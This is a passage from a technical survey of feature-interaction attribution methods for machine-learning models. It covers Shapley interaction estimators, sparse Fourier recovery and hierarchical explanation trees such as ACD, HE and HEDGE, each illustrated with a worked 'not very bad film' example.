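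Ranking features by the variance of their marginal contributions is safer than ranking them by the average. A feature has no interactions exactly when it adds the same amount in every context, which makes its variance zero. Over all orderings, the variance is 26 for "not", 22.3 for "bad", 1 for "very" and 0 for "film". "Film" is therefore dropped first, which loses no interactions. The variance can be computed from the same orderings as the average.

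Analysts can also reduce the number of features by treating each sentence as a single player. Or they can limit which interactions they count. For example, the text-clustering method HEDGE considers only interactions between neighbouring words.

### Using each masked input for every score

SHAP-IQ, a method from 2023, uses every model run to estimate all the interaction scores, whereas sampling by orderings uses each run for only some of them. The exact formula for an interaction score is a sum of the model's outputs for all subsets of features, each multiplied by a fixed positive or negative weight. A weighted sum over a random sample of subsets therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the score, and the same sample can be reused for every set of features.

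The drawback is that the random error depends on the size of the outputs as well as the size of the interactions. Adding 100 to every output in the running example would leave the true interaction scores unchanged, but it would make estimates from a small sample far noisier, because the positive and negative weights in the sample don't cancel exactly. Subtracting the baseline output first removes the effect of such a shift. The error also grows with the size of the set. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* gives an upper bound on the variance for a sample of $m$ masked inputs in which all subset sizes are equally likely. For sets of $k \geq 2$ features, the bound is proportional to $n^{k-1}/m$, so with 100 features, going from pairs to triples multiplies it by 100.

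KernelSHAP-IQ instead fits a regression to the sampled outputs, with one unknown for each set of features it scores. It is more accurate than SHAP-IQ if there are enough samples, but 100 features produce 5,050 unknowns at order 2 and 166,750 at order 3. An ordinary regression needs at least as many masked inputs as unknowns to have a unique solution.

Interaction terms can also improve estimates of ordinary Shapley values. The standard estimator, KernelSHAP, fits one number per feature to the sampled outputs. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for pairs or larger sets of features, divides each fitted term equally among its members and reports only the total for each feature. The added terms improved the estimates in the published comparisons.

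Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that a popular shortcut gives the same Shapley estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs included. The shortcut, called paired sampling, runs the model on each masked input and on its complement, in which the present and absent features trade places. A single pair shows why this works. Let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A pure interaction between $i$ and $j$ contributes $x_ix_j$ to the output, so it contributes

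$$x_ix_j-(1-x_i)(1-x_j)=x_i+x_j-1$$

to the difference between an input and its complement. The product has cancelled, and a regression on single features can fit what remains.

The same cancellation makes these differences useless for measuring pairwise interactions. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) use the differences to build a faster Shapley estimator, which chooses each new pair of masked inputs based on earlier results. For the same total computing time, it was more accurate on average than methods with a fixed sampling scheme when each model run took at least a tenth of a second and the budget was at least several thousand runs. But it ignores the half of the value function that determines the SII scores of pairs, so progress on Shapley values doesn't automatically carry over to interactions.

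### Exact scores for trees and graphs

Decision trees allow exact scores without enumerating subsets, because each leaf depends on only a few features. For example, a leaf might predict 12 and have two conditions on its path, one on feature $a$ and one on feature $b$. Half of the training cases that reach the first condition satisfy it, and a third of those satisfy the second. If a feature is absent, the tree follows both branches and weights them by these proportions. If the input to be explained satisfies both conditions, the leaf contributes $12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=2$ when both features are absent, 4 when only $a$ is present, 6 when only $b$ is present and 12 when both are.

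Adding $a$ always multiplies the contribution by 2, and adding $b$ always multiplies it by 3. The discrete derivative of the pair is $12-4-6+2=4$, which equals $2\,(2-1)(3-1)$. In general, if $r(T)$ is the leaf's contribution in the context $T$ and $q_j$ is the multiplier for feature $j$, then

$$\delta_Sr(T)=r(T)\prod_{j\in S}(q_j-1).$$

A feature that isn't on the path has a multiplier of 1, so any set that includes it has a derivative of zero. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, with 10 triples on each path. At most 320 triples can therefore have non-zero scores, whether the data have 20 columns or 1,000.

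*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli et al., 2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, which stores these products as polynomials and computes exact SII scores of any order in a single pass through the tree. An ensemble's scores are the sums of its trees' scores. In a model of California house prices, latitude had a positive Shapley value for one house. At order 2, most of that contribution moved to the interaction between latitude and longitude, so it came mainly from the house's exact location.

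These scores depend on the masking built into the tree, which uses the training proportions at each split. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* adds a fast exact algorithm for interventional masking that takes time proportional to the number of nodes for each interaction. Other recent work uses Owen's integral to compute single-feature Shapley values. In the leaf above, $a$ adds $2(1+2p)$ if $b$ is present with probability $p$. The Shapley value of $a$ is the average of this over all $p$ from 0 to 1, which is 4. The expression is linear in $p$, so this average equals its value at $p=\tfrac12$. Longer paths produce polynomials of higher degree, which can be averaged exactly using a few well-chosen values of $p$. Rundel and colleagues list three papers from 2026 that use this method for tree ensembles.

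Graph neural networks can have a similar structure. In a three-layer network, for instance, each node's representation depends only on nodes up to three steps away. If the output is a sum over nodes, features that never share a neighbourhood cannot interact. GraphSHAP-IQ computes exact interactions for such networks, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* used its results as the reference for graphs too large to enumerate.

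### Fitting a simpler model

Most language and image models have no such structure, but an analyst can fit a simpler model to the original model's outputs on a sample of masked inputs, then compute the simpler model's interactions exactly. How accurately these scores describe the original model depends on how well the simpler model fits it.

In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) fit a tensor network, which represents a very large table of coefficients as a chain or tree of small tables. In the running example, their method finds the joint effect of "not" and "bad" by setting all other words to a common level $p$ between absent and present, which gives $8+3p$. For $k$ features out of $n$, the joint effect is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n-k$, so $n-k+1$ levels are enough to determine it. Each level takes $2^k$ evaluations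 of the fitted network, so among 20 features a pair needs 76 evaluations and a triple needs 144.

On standard tabular datasets, this method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy. The method depends on the model being close to a tensor network of modest size near the input. Heidari and colleagues show that if the fitted network is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ on any subset, an interaction score for $k$ features is wrong by at most $2^k\varepsilon$. For three features, this bound is eight times the largest error in the fit.

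*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proposed ProxySHAP in May 2026, a method that fits boosted decision trees and then tries to correct their errors. It runs the model on a sample of masked inputs, trains the trees to predict the outputs from the masks, and computes the trees' exact interactions. It then applies SHAP-IQ's sampling formula to the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions. Since the indices are linear, adding the two sets of scores gives an estimate of the model's interactions.

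Suppose the trees learn everything about "not very bad film" except the three-word effect. They give "not" and "bad" an SII score of 8. The remaining error is a pure three-word interaction of +3, which adds 1.5 to the pair's score and brings it to the correct 9.5. The correction is less noisy than applying SHAP-IQ directly to the model, because the largest error is 3, while the largest output is 8 in absolute value.

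For inputs with more features, however, the noise in the correction can exceed the error it is meant to remove. The paper recommends the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masked inputs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. With 100 features, that means far more than 100 masked inputs for pairs and far more than 10,000 for triples.

In tests on 54 tabular, image, text and graph datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ and the earlier tree-based method ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. For inputs with up to 25 features, error was measured against exact scores from full enumeration. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which favours a method that fits boosted trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks. On CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the correction made the computation about ten times slower without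 improving the explanations. The tests used shapiq, a Python library for Shapley interactions that also includes TreeSHAP-IQ.

### Sparse recovery for long texts

At several hundred words, even a list of all the triples is impractical. Sparse recovery instead looks directly for the few interactions that matter, on the assumption that the rest are close to zero. It usually works with Fourier coefficients, defined as

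$$F(T)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

A Fourier coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction score of the set divided by $(-2)^{|T|}$. For "not" and "bad", it is $9.5/4=2.375$. The running example has these non-zero coefficients:

| Set | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | −0.625 |
| not | 0 | −2.375 |
| very | 0 | 0.125 |
| bad | −6 | 1.125 |
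| film | 1 | −0.5 |
| not, bad | 8 | 2.375 |
| very, bad | −2 | −0.125 |
| not, very | 0 | 0.375 |
| not, very, bad | 3 | −0.375 |

The Möbius version of this game is sparser, with five nonzero coefficients against nine in the Fourier version. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) nevertheless chose the Fourier version for *SPEX* because it keeps small errors in the model's outputs small. A Möbius coefficient adds and subtracts $2^{|T|}$ outputs without averaging them, so their errors accumulate.

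SPEX uses a search method from error-correcting codes, which are used in digital communication. It designs the masked inputs in groups so that the many unknown coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and only the sum of the coefficients in each bin can be measured. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To identify the features that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the group of masked inputs with certain features switched between present and absent. Switching "not" reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes "not" and leaves the others unchanged. Switching each word in turn therefore identifies the pair "not" and "bad", because the sign of its coefficient reverses for those two words and stays the same for "very" and "film".

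SPEX uses an error-correcting code to switch features in combinations, which identifies a set of up to five features in about $5\log_2 n$ repetitions, instead of the $n$ needed to test each feature separately. It then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins, which leaves more bins with a single large coefficient, and continues until it finds no more. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of $n$, so 1,000 features need about one and a half times as many runs as 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 20,000 runs for 100 features.

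Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering tasks, using models that are now dated. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' output on randomly masked text up to 20% better than methods that score only single features. The answer to one question depended on three of 128 sentences. Of the 341,376 possible triples, the strongest one SPEX found was the three sentences that human annotators had marked.

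Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to explain an error by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but they offer the prompt as an illustration and report no tests with other wordings.

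ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs for the same accuracy. It draws random masks, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, converts the trees to Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests. Because fitting the trees also takes time, ProxySPEX was only about three times faster overall for a sentiment model and five times faster for CLIP. The runs can still be slow. In a study of attention heads (components that pass information between words) in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each run meant answering 120 history questions with some heads switched off, and 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one H100 processor.

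Both papers measure accuracy on random masks that remove about half of the features. For a 300-word review, 95% of such masks keep between about 133 and 167 words, so the test almost never includes a nearly complete review. Butler and colleagues note that ordinary Shapley values predict these outputs worse than a constant would. But this test puts Shapley values at a disadvantage, because they are the best fit under weights that favour nearly empty and nearly full inputs.

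Converting the coefficients to STII is also risky, because STII's lower-order scores describe nearly empty inputs, which these masks seldom include. The score of "not" at order 2 is −2 times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of all sets that contain "not". These four coefficients sum to zero, so the correct score is 0. If the method discarded only the small coefficient for "not very bad", the score would be −0.75.

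### Do large interactions contain smaller ones?

ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchical, in which a set of features with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients too. Boosted trees need this pattern because they choose one split at a time. In $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, a tree can find $x_1$ first and then the features that interact with it. The trees performed poorly in a test on artificial functions made of ten random five-feature interactions without their subsets.

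To measure the regularity, they took the largest coefficients of a model, removed one feature at a time from each set, and counted how often the smaller set was also on the list. The seven largest coefficients in the running example are those of the empty set, "not", "bad", "film", "not bad", "not very" and "not very bad". The first five pass completely. "Not very" passes for one of its two subsets, because "very" is missing, and "not very bad" for two of three, because "very bad" is missing. The average is 88%. (The empty set counts as a pass.)

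In 20 samples from sentiment analysis and image captioning, the average was consistently above 80%. The coefficients came from SPEX, which doesn't use trees, so the choice of boosted trees did not produce the result. But the models were CLIP and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, so the evidence for the large generative models that the paper also discusses is indirect.

The finding is also weaker evidence of joint effects than it first appears. In a model that outputs 1 only if three particular words are all present, no pair has any joint effect without the third word. But the Fourier coefficients of all eight subsets of the three words have the same size, 1/8, so this model would score 100% on the test. A high score therefore rules out models in which only the triple's Fourier coefficient is large, but doesn't show that the pairs inside a strong triple interact without the third word.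 In the running example, "not very" has a Fourier coefficient of 0.375 and a Möbius coefficient of 0.

A hierarchy of subsets is also different from a tree of clusters. The phrase "not very bad" contains three overlapping pairs of words, and all three can have large coefficients at once. A tree can place only one of these pairs below the triple, because two clusters in a tree can't overlap unless one contains the other. Even a model with a perfect hierarchy of subsets may therefore have interactions that no single tree can represent.

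## How are interacting features merged into a tree?

A tree can hold only one of the overlapping pairs inside "not very bad", so an algorithm that builds one has to choose among them. Agglomerative methods make the choice by comparing interaction scores:

1. Score the interaction between every two clusters. At the start, each feature is a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters with the strongest interaction.
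3. Treat the merged cluster as one player.
4. Score the pairs again in this smaller game, and return to step 2 until a single cluster remains.

Building a tree from $n$ features takes $n-1$ merges. The analyst chooses which interaction index to use, whether to rank pairs by the sign or the size of their scores, whether to rescore after each merge or apply a fixed linkage rule to the initial scores, and whether to merge only neighbouring features.

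### Merging the four words

The table shows the three merges for "not very bad film" when pairs are ranked by the size of their interaction and rescored each time. The number after each merge is the size of the interaction between the two clusters it joins.

| Index and rule | First merge | Second merge | Third merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII, any words | "not … bad", 9.5 | "very" joins, 1 | "film" joins, 0 |
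| STII at order 3, any words | "not … bad", 8 | "very" joins, 1 | "film" joins, 0 |
| SII, neighbours only | "not very", 1.5 | "bad" joins, 9 | "film" joins, 0 |
| STII at order 3, neighbours only | "very bad", 2 | "not" joins, 11 | "film" joins, 0 |

The choice of index doesn't affect the tree if any two words may merge. It does under the contiguity constraint, because "not" and "bad" can't merge directly and the two remaining pairs are close in strength. Each pair gets a share $s$ of the three-word interaction's +3, so "very bad" scores $-2+3s$ and "not very" scores $3s$. These are equally strong at $s=\tfrac13$, the share STII gives at order 2, so STII produces a tie. "Very bad" merges first if the share is smaller, and "not very" merges first if it is larger, as with SII's share of one half.

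The constraint also allows a merge to be stronger than the one before it, whereas in an ordinary dendrogram each merge is weaker than the last. Here "not very" merges at 1.5 and "bad" joins it at 9. A cut at 5 would keep the second merge but remove the first, which the second depends on. Trees like this are easier to read by the order of the merges than by height.

"Film" joins last in every version. Its interaction is 0, but a full tree must include every feature. An analyst who wants the clusters to represent interactions could stop merging once the strongest remaining score falls below a threshold, and leave "film" outside.

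### Sign, size and rescoring

Ranking pairs by signed interaction value would first merge those that raise the score together and leave substitutes and opposing pairs until last. Under order-3 STII, "very bad" scores −2, so it would rank below "bad film", whose words don't interact. Ranking by absolute value avoids this, but it mixes cooperating and redundant features in one tree.

Rescoring includes the higher-order interactions, which fixed linkage never uses. After "not" and "very" merge, their joint interaction with "bad" is $8-2+3=9$. Average linkage on the absolute values of the original SII scores would give $\tfrac12(9.5+0.5)=5$.

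Treating merged features as a single player takes more computation, because under SII a merge can change the scores of pairs outside it. In a product of four features, every pair scores 1/3. Once two of the features merge, the game is a product of three players, and the score of the other two features as a pair rises to 1/2. Linkage rules need no further runs of the model.

Merging can also destroy the interaction that a tree is meant to show. In the majority vote among three voters, every pair has an SII of 0, so the first merge is arbitrary. The merged pair then has a majority by itself, so the third voter never matters and the second merge also scores 0. The resulting tree shows three voters who don't interact, although no voter can win alone. Since the algorithm is greedy, it never undoes the first merge.

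### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced hierarchies of this kind for neural networks with a method called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). ACD derives its scores from the network's internal computations instead of using Shapley values or masked inputs.

For a chosen group of features, ACD splits the output of every layer into a part $\beta$ that it credits to the group and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. Where a layer multiplies its input by weights, the method multiplies each part separately and divides the layer's constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the rule is

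$$\beta_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta),\qquad \gamma_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta).$$

The group's importance is the value of $\beta$ at the last layer, before the scores become probabilities. Computing it takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network. The two parts always add up to the true output, but how it is split between them depends on a convention. For example, if a unit receives 3 from the group and −5 from the rest, its output is 0, but the rule assigns 3 to the group and −3 to the rest.

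ACD builds the tree from a queue of groups, which initially contains each feature as its own group. At each step, it adds the groups near the top of the queue to the tree and forms new candidates by extending each of them by one adjacent word or pixel. It ranks each candidate by its importance minus that of the group it extends. This difference includes the effect the new feature has on its own, so ACD's hierarchies mix importance with interaction. In the running example, if $v(S)$ were the importance score, adding "film" to any group would give the candidate a ranking score of 1, even though "film" interacts with nothing.

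Singh and colleagues illustrated the method on an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, which they had trained on film reviews. One review contained the phrases "a great ensemble cast" and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The tree showed that the model correctly scored the first as positive and the second as negative, and went wrong only where the two were merged. For an image of a hockey puck, the tree showed that a network relied on the player's skates as well as the puck. A list of scores for single words or pixels wouldn't show which merge introduced an error.

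They also asked eleven graduate students, who had all taken a machine-learning class, to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. The less accurate model was a copy of the other with some weights scrambled. On film reviews, the students did best with ACD, and significantly better than with two common methods for scoring features. But they did not do significantly better than with the same decomposition scores shown without a tree, which is the comparison that isolates the value of the hierarchy. On photographs, only ACD beat guessing, but the p-values for its advantage over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15. The students also ranked ACD highest for making them trust a model, although a persuasive picture could increase trust whether or not it is accurate.

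Singh and colleagues also tested the tree's stability under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. They applied five kinds of attack to images of handwritten digits and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 when they replaced the decomposition scores with the effect of blanking out each group. They took this as evidence that the tree captures what is fundamental in an image and ignores spurious noise. But the noise changed the model's answer, so a tree that hardly changes in response may miss the cause of the error.

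### Interaction trees

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built their trees from the interaction benefit. Only neighbouring clusters can merge, and the algorithm picks the pair $a$, $b$ with the highest ratio

$$r(a,b)=\frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}|+|B_{a'a}|+|B_{bb'}|+|\phi_a|+|\phi_b|}.$$

Here $B_{ab}$ is the benefit between clusters $a$ and $b$, $a'$ is the neighbour to the left of $a$, $b'$ is the neighbour to the right of $b$, and $\phi_a$ is the Shapley value of $a$ when it is treated as one player. A pair merges early if its interaction is large compared with the two clusters' own Shapley values and their interactions with these neighbours.

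In the running example, "not" and "very" have a ratio of $1.5/(1.5+0.5+5+0)\approx0.21$, and "very" and "bad" have a ratio of $0.5/(0.5+1.5+0+0+2)\approx0.13$, so "not" and "very" merge first. The benefit between "not very" and "bad" is 7.5, and their Shapley values are 4.5 and −2, so the second merge has a ratio of $7.5/14\approx0.54$. The benefits at the inner nodes have the same total in every tree, so the choice of tree only affects how that total is split among the nodes.

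Dividing by the clusters' own effects can make the tree join a pair of words with a negligible effect on the prediction before a pair with a much larger one. Suppose two words add nothing separately and 0.01 together. Each has a Shapley value of 0.005, and if neither interacts with its other neighbour, their ratio is 0.5. Two words that each add 1 separately and a further 2 together have Shapley values of 2 but a ratio of only 1/3, so the tree would join the first pair earlier.

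Two companion ratios describe what a merge leaves out. One has the same denominator, but its numerator is the interaction with the outer neighbours, $|B_{a'a}|+|B_{bb'}|$. For "not very" this ratio is $0.5/7\approx0.07$. The other, $t$, compares the interactions that cross the join with the correction for interactions inside the two clusters. When "bad" joins "not very", the crossing interactions sum to 9 and the correction is −1.5, so $t=9/10.5\approx0.86$.

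### How well the merging ratio works

To test the ratio against known answers, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built 2,048 logical formulas, each with 11 inputs of 0 or 1. Half of the formulas used AND to join inputs into groups and OR to join the groups, while the other half used OR within groups and AND between them. The table gives the share of true groups that each merging rule recovered.

| Merging rule | AND groups | OR groups |
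|---|---|---|
| Ratio $r(a,b)$ | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Largest pairwise interaction, with its sign | 99.8% | 0% |
| Largest pairwise interaction, by size | 61.3% | 61.2% |

The zero comes from ranking by sign. Inputs joined by OR are substitutes, so their interactions are negative, and a signed rule joins members of different groups before members of the same one. Ranking by size only partly fixes this. The ratio recovers nearly all the groups of both kinds, compared with 27.8% for random merging. But a binary tree also has to create groups that the formula doesn't contain, so even the ratio's F1 score, which penalises extra groups, was only about 45%.

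For real models the correct answer is unknown, so Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took the most important phrase in each tree, scattered its words to random positions in the sentence, and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. They compared their trees with those of HEDGE, the top-down method that Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. The difference was clear for the LSTM (0.036 against 0.004) and for a convolutional network (0.063 against 0.023). It was much smaller for BERT (0.037 against 0.033) and for ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs (0.133 against 0.131). These last two differences are too small to mean much without error estimates.

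Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the trees resemble grammatical structure by comparing them with the output of an automatic parser. They did this for models trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and for models trained to classify film reviews. An F1 score of 100 would be a perfect match.

| Tree | Grammaticality | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
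| Convolutional network | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random merging | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Always branching to the right | 60.5 | 47.4 |

Most of the scores are near or below those of random merging. BERT is the exception on the grammar task, where it tended to build noun phrases first and attach the subject almost last. But a rule that always branches to the right, regardless of the words, fits English grammar far better than any model's tree. On film reviews, the first merges often joined clearly positive or negative words. In one negative review, the interaction with "inconsistent" turned the contribution of "emotional" from positive to negative.

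Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the networks' logic differs from human knowledge. That may be true, since classifying sentiment requires little syntax. But a poor fit could also come from the greedy algorithm or from noisy scores. They estimated the Shapley values by sampling, and the estimates for BERT were less stable than those for the other models they checked.

### Letting distant words merge

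Zhang, Xie and colleagues searched only coalitions of contiguous words, and justified this by citing an earlier result that separated words interact much less than adjacent ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the assumption on film reviews by looking for distant pairs with a higher ratio than the best neighbouring pair. Over the first five merges, the share of such cases stayed at or below 3% for BERT but reached 16% for ELMo and 19% for the LSTM.

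The check is lenient because the denominator for a distant pair includes interactions with up to four neighbours instead of two, which lowers the ratio. Even so, "not" and "bad" in the running example would count as a failure, with a ratio of $9.5/18.5\approx0.51$, compared with 0.21 for "not very".

In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue for dropping the contiguity constraint. They point out that BERT and similar models relate all words to one another in parallel, so nothing in the architecture favours neighbours. On that reasoning, BERT should break the assumption more often than an LSTM, which reads in sequence, but the check found the opposite. Their stronger argument is that some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, require comparing distant parts of the input. In one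 of their examples, "buffet" occurs in both sentences, and "has a" in one corresponds to "available" in the other. A contiguous cluster can't contain such a match without also containing everything in between.

Their method, HE, measures how much one cluster changes the explanation of another. It starts from any attribution method $A$ that scores a group of words, and adds up the changes in both directions:

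$$\phi_{ij}=|A(g_i)-A^{-g_j}(g_i)|+|A(g_j)-A^{-g_i}(g_j)|,$$

where $A^{-g_j}(g_i)$ is the score of cluster $g_i$ after the removal of $g_j$. The two clusters with the highest total merge, wherever they stand in the text.

With leave-one-out as the attribution method, a cluster's score is the fall in the output when only that cluster is removed. Removing "not" from "not very bad film" lowers the output from 4 to −7, so "not" scores 11. With "bad" already gone, removing "not" changes nothing, so its score falls by 11. With "not" already gone, the score of "bad" also falls by 11, from 3 to −8. In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, an earlier version of the work, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that the two changes are always equal. Apart from its sign, each change is the discrete derivative of the pair with all the other features present.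 This version of HE is therefore an interaction index that puts all its weight on the largest context, whereas STII favours the smallest ones.

In the running example, HE gives "not" and "bad" a score of 22, "not" and "very" 6, and "very" and "bad" 2. After "not" and "bad" merge, "very" joins at 2 and "film" at 0. SII produces the same tree without the constraint.

### Accuracy and cost of HE

Ju and colleagues tested HE on BERT, trained to classify film reviews and to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They deleted the 10% or 20% of words that each method ranked highest, or replaced them with padding, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The second version of HE uses LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of the input. The table shows the average drop across both tasks, in percentage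 points.

| Method | Without a tree | With HE's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 52.5 | 63.6 |
| LIME | 62.5 | 68.5 |

HEDGE scored 54.7 and ACD 47.9, both lower than plain leave-one-out. In a separate comparison, Ju and colleagues restricted the leave-one-out version to merging adjacent clusters. It did better than random merging, but worse than the unrestricted version at every share of words removed, on both tasks. This is the most direct evidence that the adjacency constraint loses useful information about BERT.

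The margins over other methods are less reliable. Leave-one-out ranks a group by how far the probability falls when padding replaces it, and the padding test measures almost the same thing. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that such tests tend to favour methods based on erasing words. For the LIME version, scores from different levels of the tree aren't comparable, so they evaluated each level separately and reported the best result. To compensate, they reported the best of ten runs for plain LIME. They didn't run a study with human readers, who may find clusters of scattered words harder to follow. Nested brackets can't display these clusters, so HE's diagrams show only the newly merged group in each row.

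With leave-one-out, the context always contains all the other words, so a merge leaves the scores of uninvolved pairs unchanged, and only pairs that include the new cluster need scoring. A text of $n$ words needs $(n-1)^2$ pair scores in total, or 361 for 20 words. Each score takes one new run of the model if the analyst stores earlier outputs. A 300-word text needs about 89,000 runs, which take 15 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. The contiguity constraint, which lets only neighbours merge, makes the phrases readable and also reduces the number of pairs to fewer than 900, which take about nine seconds to score.

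### Poincaré Explanation

In *PE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) try to keep the distant merges with less computation than HE. Their method, Poincaré Explanation, adds information about language to the scores. It projects BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. The method uses two projections, both trained beforehand. One places each text near a point that represents its class, and the other arranges words so that the distances between them reflect a grammatical parse.

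The third ingredient is what the paper calls a Shapley score, but the formula is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})$, which is leave-one-out. Chen, Li and colleagues assume that the largest context already includes what a word contributes in smaller ones. In the running example it doesn't:

| | "not" | "very" | "bad" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 |

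Leave-one-out gives each word the full value of every interaction it belongs to, so the sum of the scores is four times too large and the score for "bad" changes sign.

To build the tree, the method gives each pair of words the weight

$$e_{jj'}=-\tilde\phi(j\vee j')+\alpha_1\,d_{\text{meaning}}(j,j')+\tfrac12\alpha_2\,\bigl(\text{depth}_j+\text{depth}_{j'}\bigr)$$

and merges the pair with the smallest weight first. The first term is the leave-one-out score of the two words together. The others measure how far apart the words are in the projection for meaning, and how deep they lie in the parse. None of the three measures an interaction. With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ at zero, which the paper's search over settings allows, "not" and "film" would merge first. Removing both lowers the output by 12, more than for any other pair, although the two words don't interact at all.

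Chen, Li and colleagues also try to prove that this order of merging minimises a standard cost function for hierarchies, but their proof fails for three words. The function multiplies each pair's weight by the size of the smallest cluster containing both words, then adds the results. If words 1 and 2 merge first, the cost is $2e_{12}+3e_{13}+3e_{23}$. This is the lowest cost of the three possible first merges when $e_{12}$ is the largest weight, not the smallest. The proof's formula for this case leaves out part of the cost.

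In the published set-up, the method built a tree in 2.2 seconds on average for restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, compared with 16.2 seconds for HE with leave-one-out, 20.4 for HE with LIME and 70.3 for HEDGE. Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also aimed for speed in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. On short film reviews, deleting the 20% of words that Poincaré Explanation ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.352, against 0.117 for HE with leave-one-out. But the ranking scores each word by its leave-one-out score minus two distances in the projections. It doesn't use the tree, so the test can't show whether the clusters are right. Removing the leave-one-out term worsened the results most, and HE uses the same quantity, so it is unclear why HE's drop was only a third as large. Ju and colleagues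 had reported a drop of 0.563 for HE in the same kind of test on another set of film reviews.

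## How are features split where they interact least?

A bottom-up method computes its hardest scores first. Before any words merge, each one is a separate player, and the interaction of two words depends on contexts formed by all the others. Splitting starts with the whole text, and a single cut leaves only two players. Computing their interaction requires running the model four times: on the whole text, on each part alone and on the empty input.

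HEDGE, the method from *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, builds its tree from the top down by splitting the text where its parts interact least. Twenty words can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, so HEDGE considers only cuts between neighbouring words, which leaves 19 options.

### The splitting procedure

HEDGE keeps a partition of the text into spans, which are runs of consecutive words, and refines it one cut at a time:

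1. Start with a single span that contains the whole text.
2. For every possible cut inside every current span, score the interaction between the part on the left and the part on the right.
3. Make the cut with the lowest score.
4. Give each of the two new spans an importance score, and record the new partition as the next level of the tree.
5. Return to step 2 until every span is a single word.

The interaction score is the SII of the two parts, where each span of the current partition counts as one player. After a few cuts there are many players, so HEDGE uses only the $m$ nearest spans, at most, as context, assuming that words interact most with nearby words. Chen, Zheng and Ji set $m$ to 2. Two neighbouring spans allow four contexts, and each context takes four model runs, so scoring a cut takes at most 16 runs. Padding tokens replace the absent words, and the output is the probability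 of the class the model predicted for the full text.

The importance score of a span is a separate quantity:

$$\psi(S)=f_{\hat y}(S)-\max_{y\neq\hat y}f_y(S).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $f_y(S)$ is the model's output for class $y$ given only the span $S$. The score is positive if the span alone would lead to the same prediction. HEDGE uses interactions to choose where to cut, but scores each span without the surrounding text.

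### Splitting the four words

In "not very bad film", let the example's score stand for both the model's output and the importance of a span. There are three possible first cuts:

- after "not", the interaction is $4-0-(-7)=11$;
- after "very", it is $4-0-(-5)=9$;
- after "bad", it is $4-3-1=0$.

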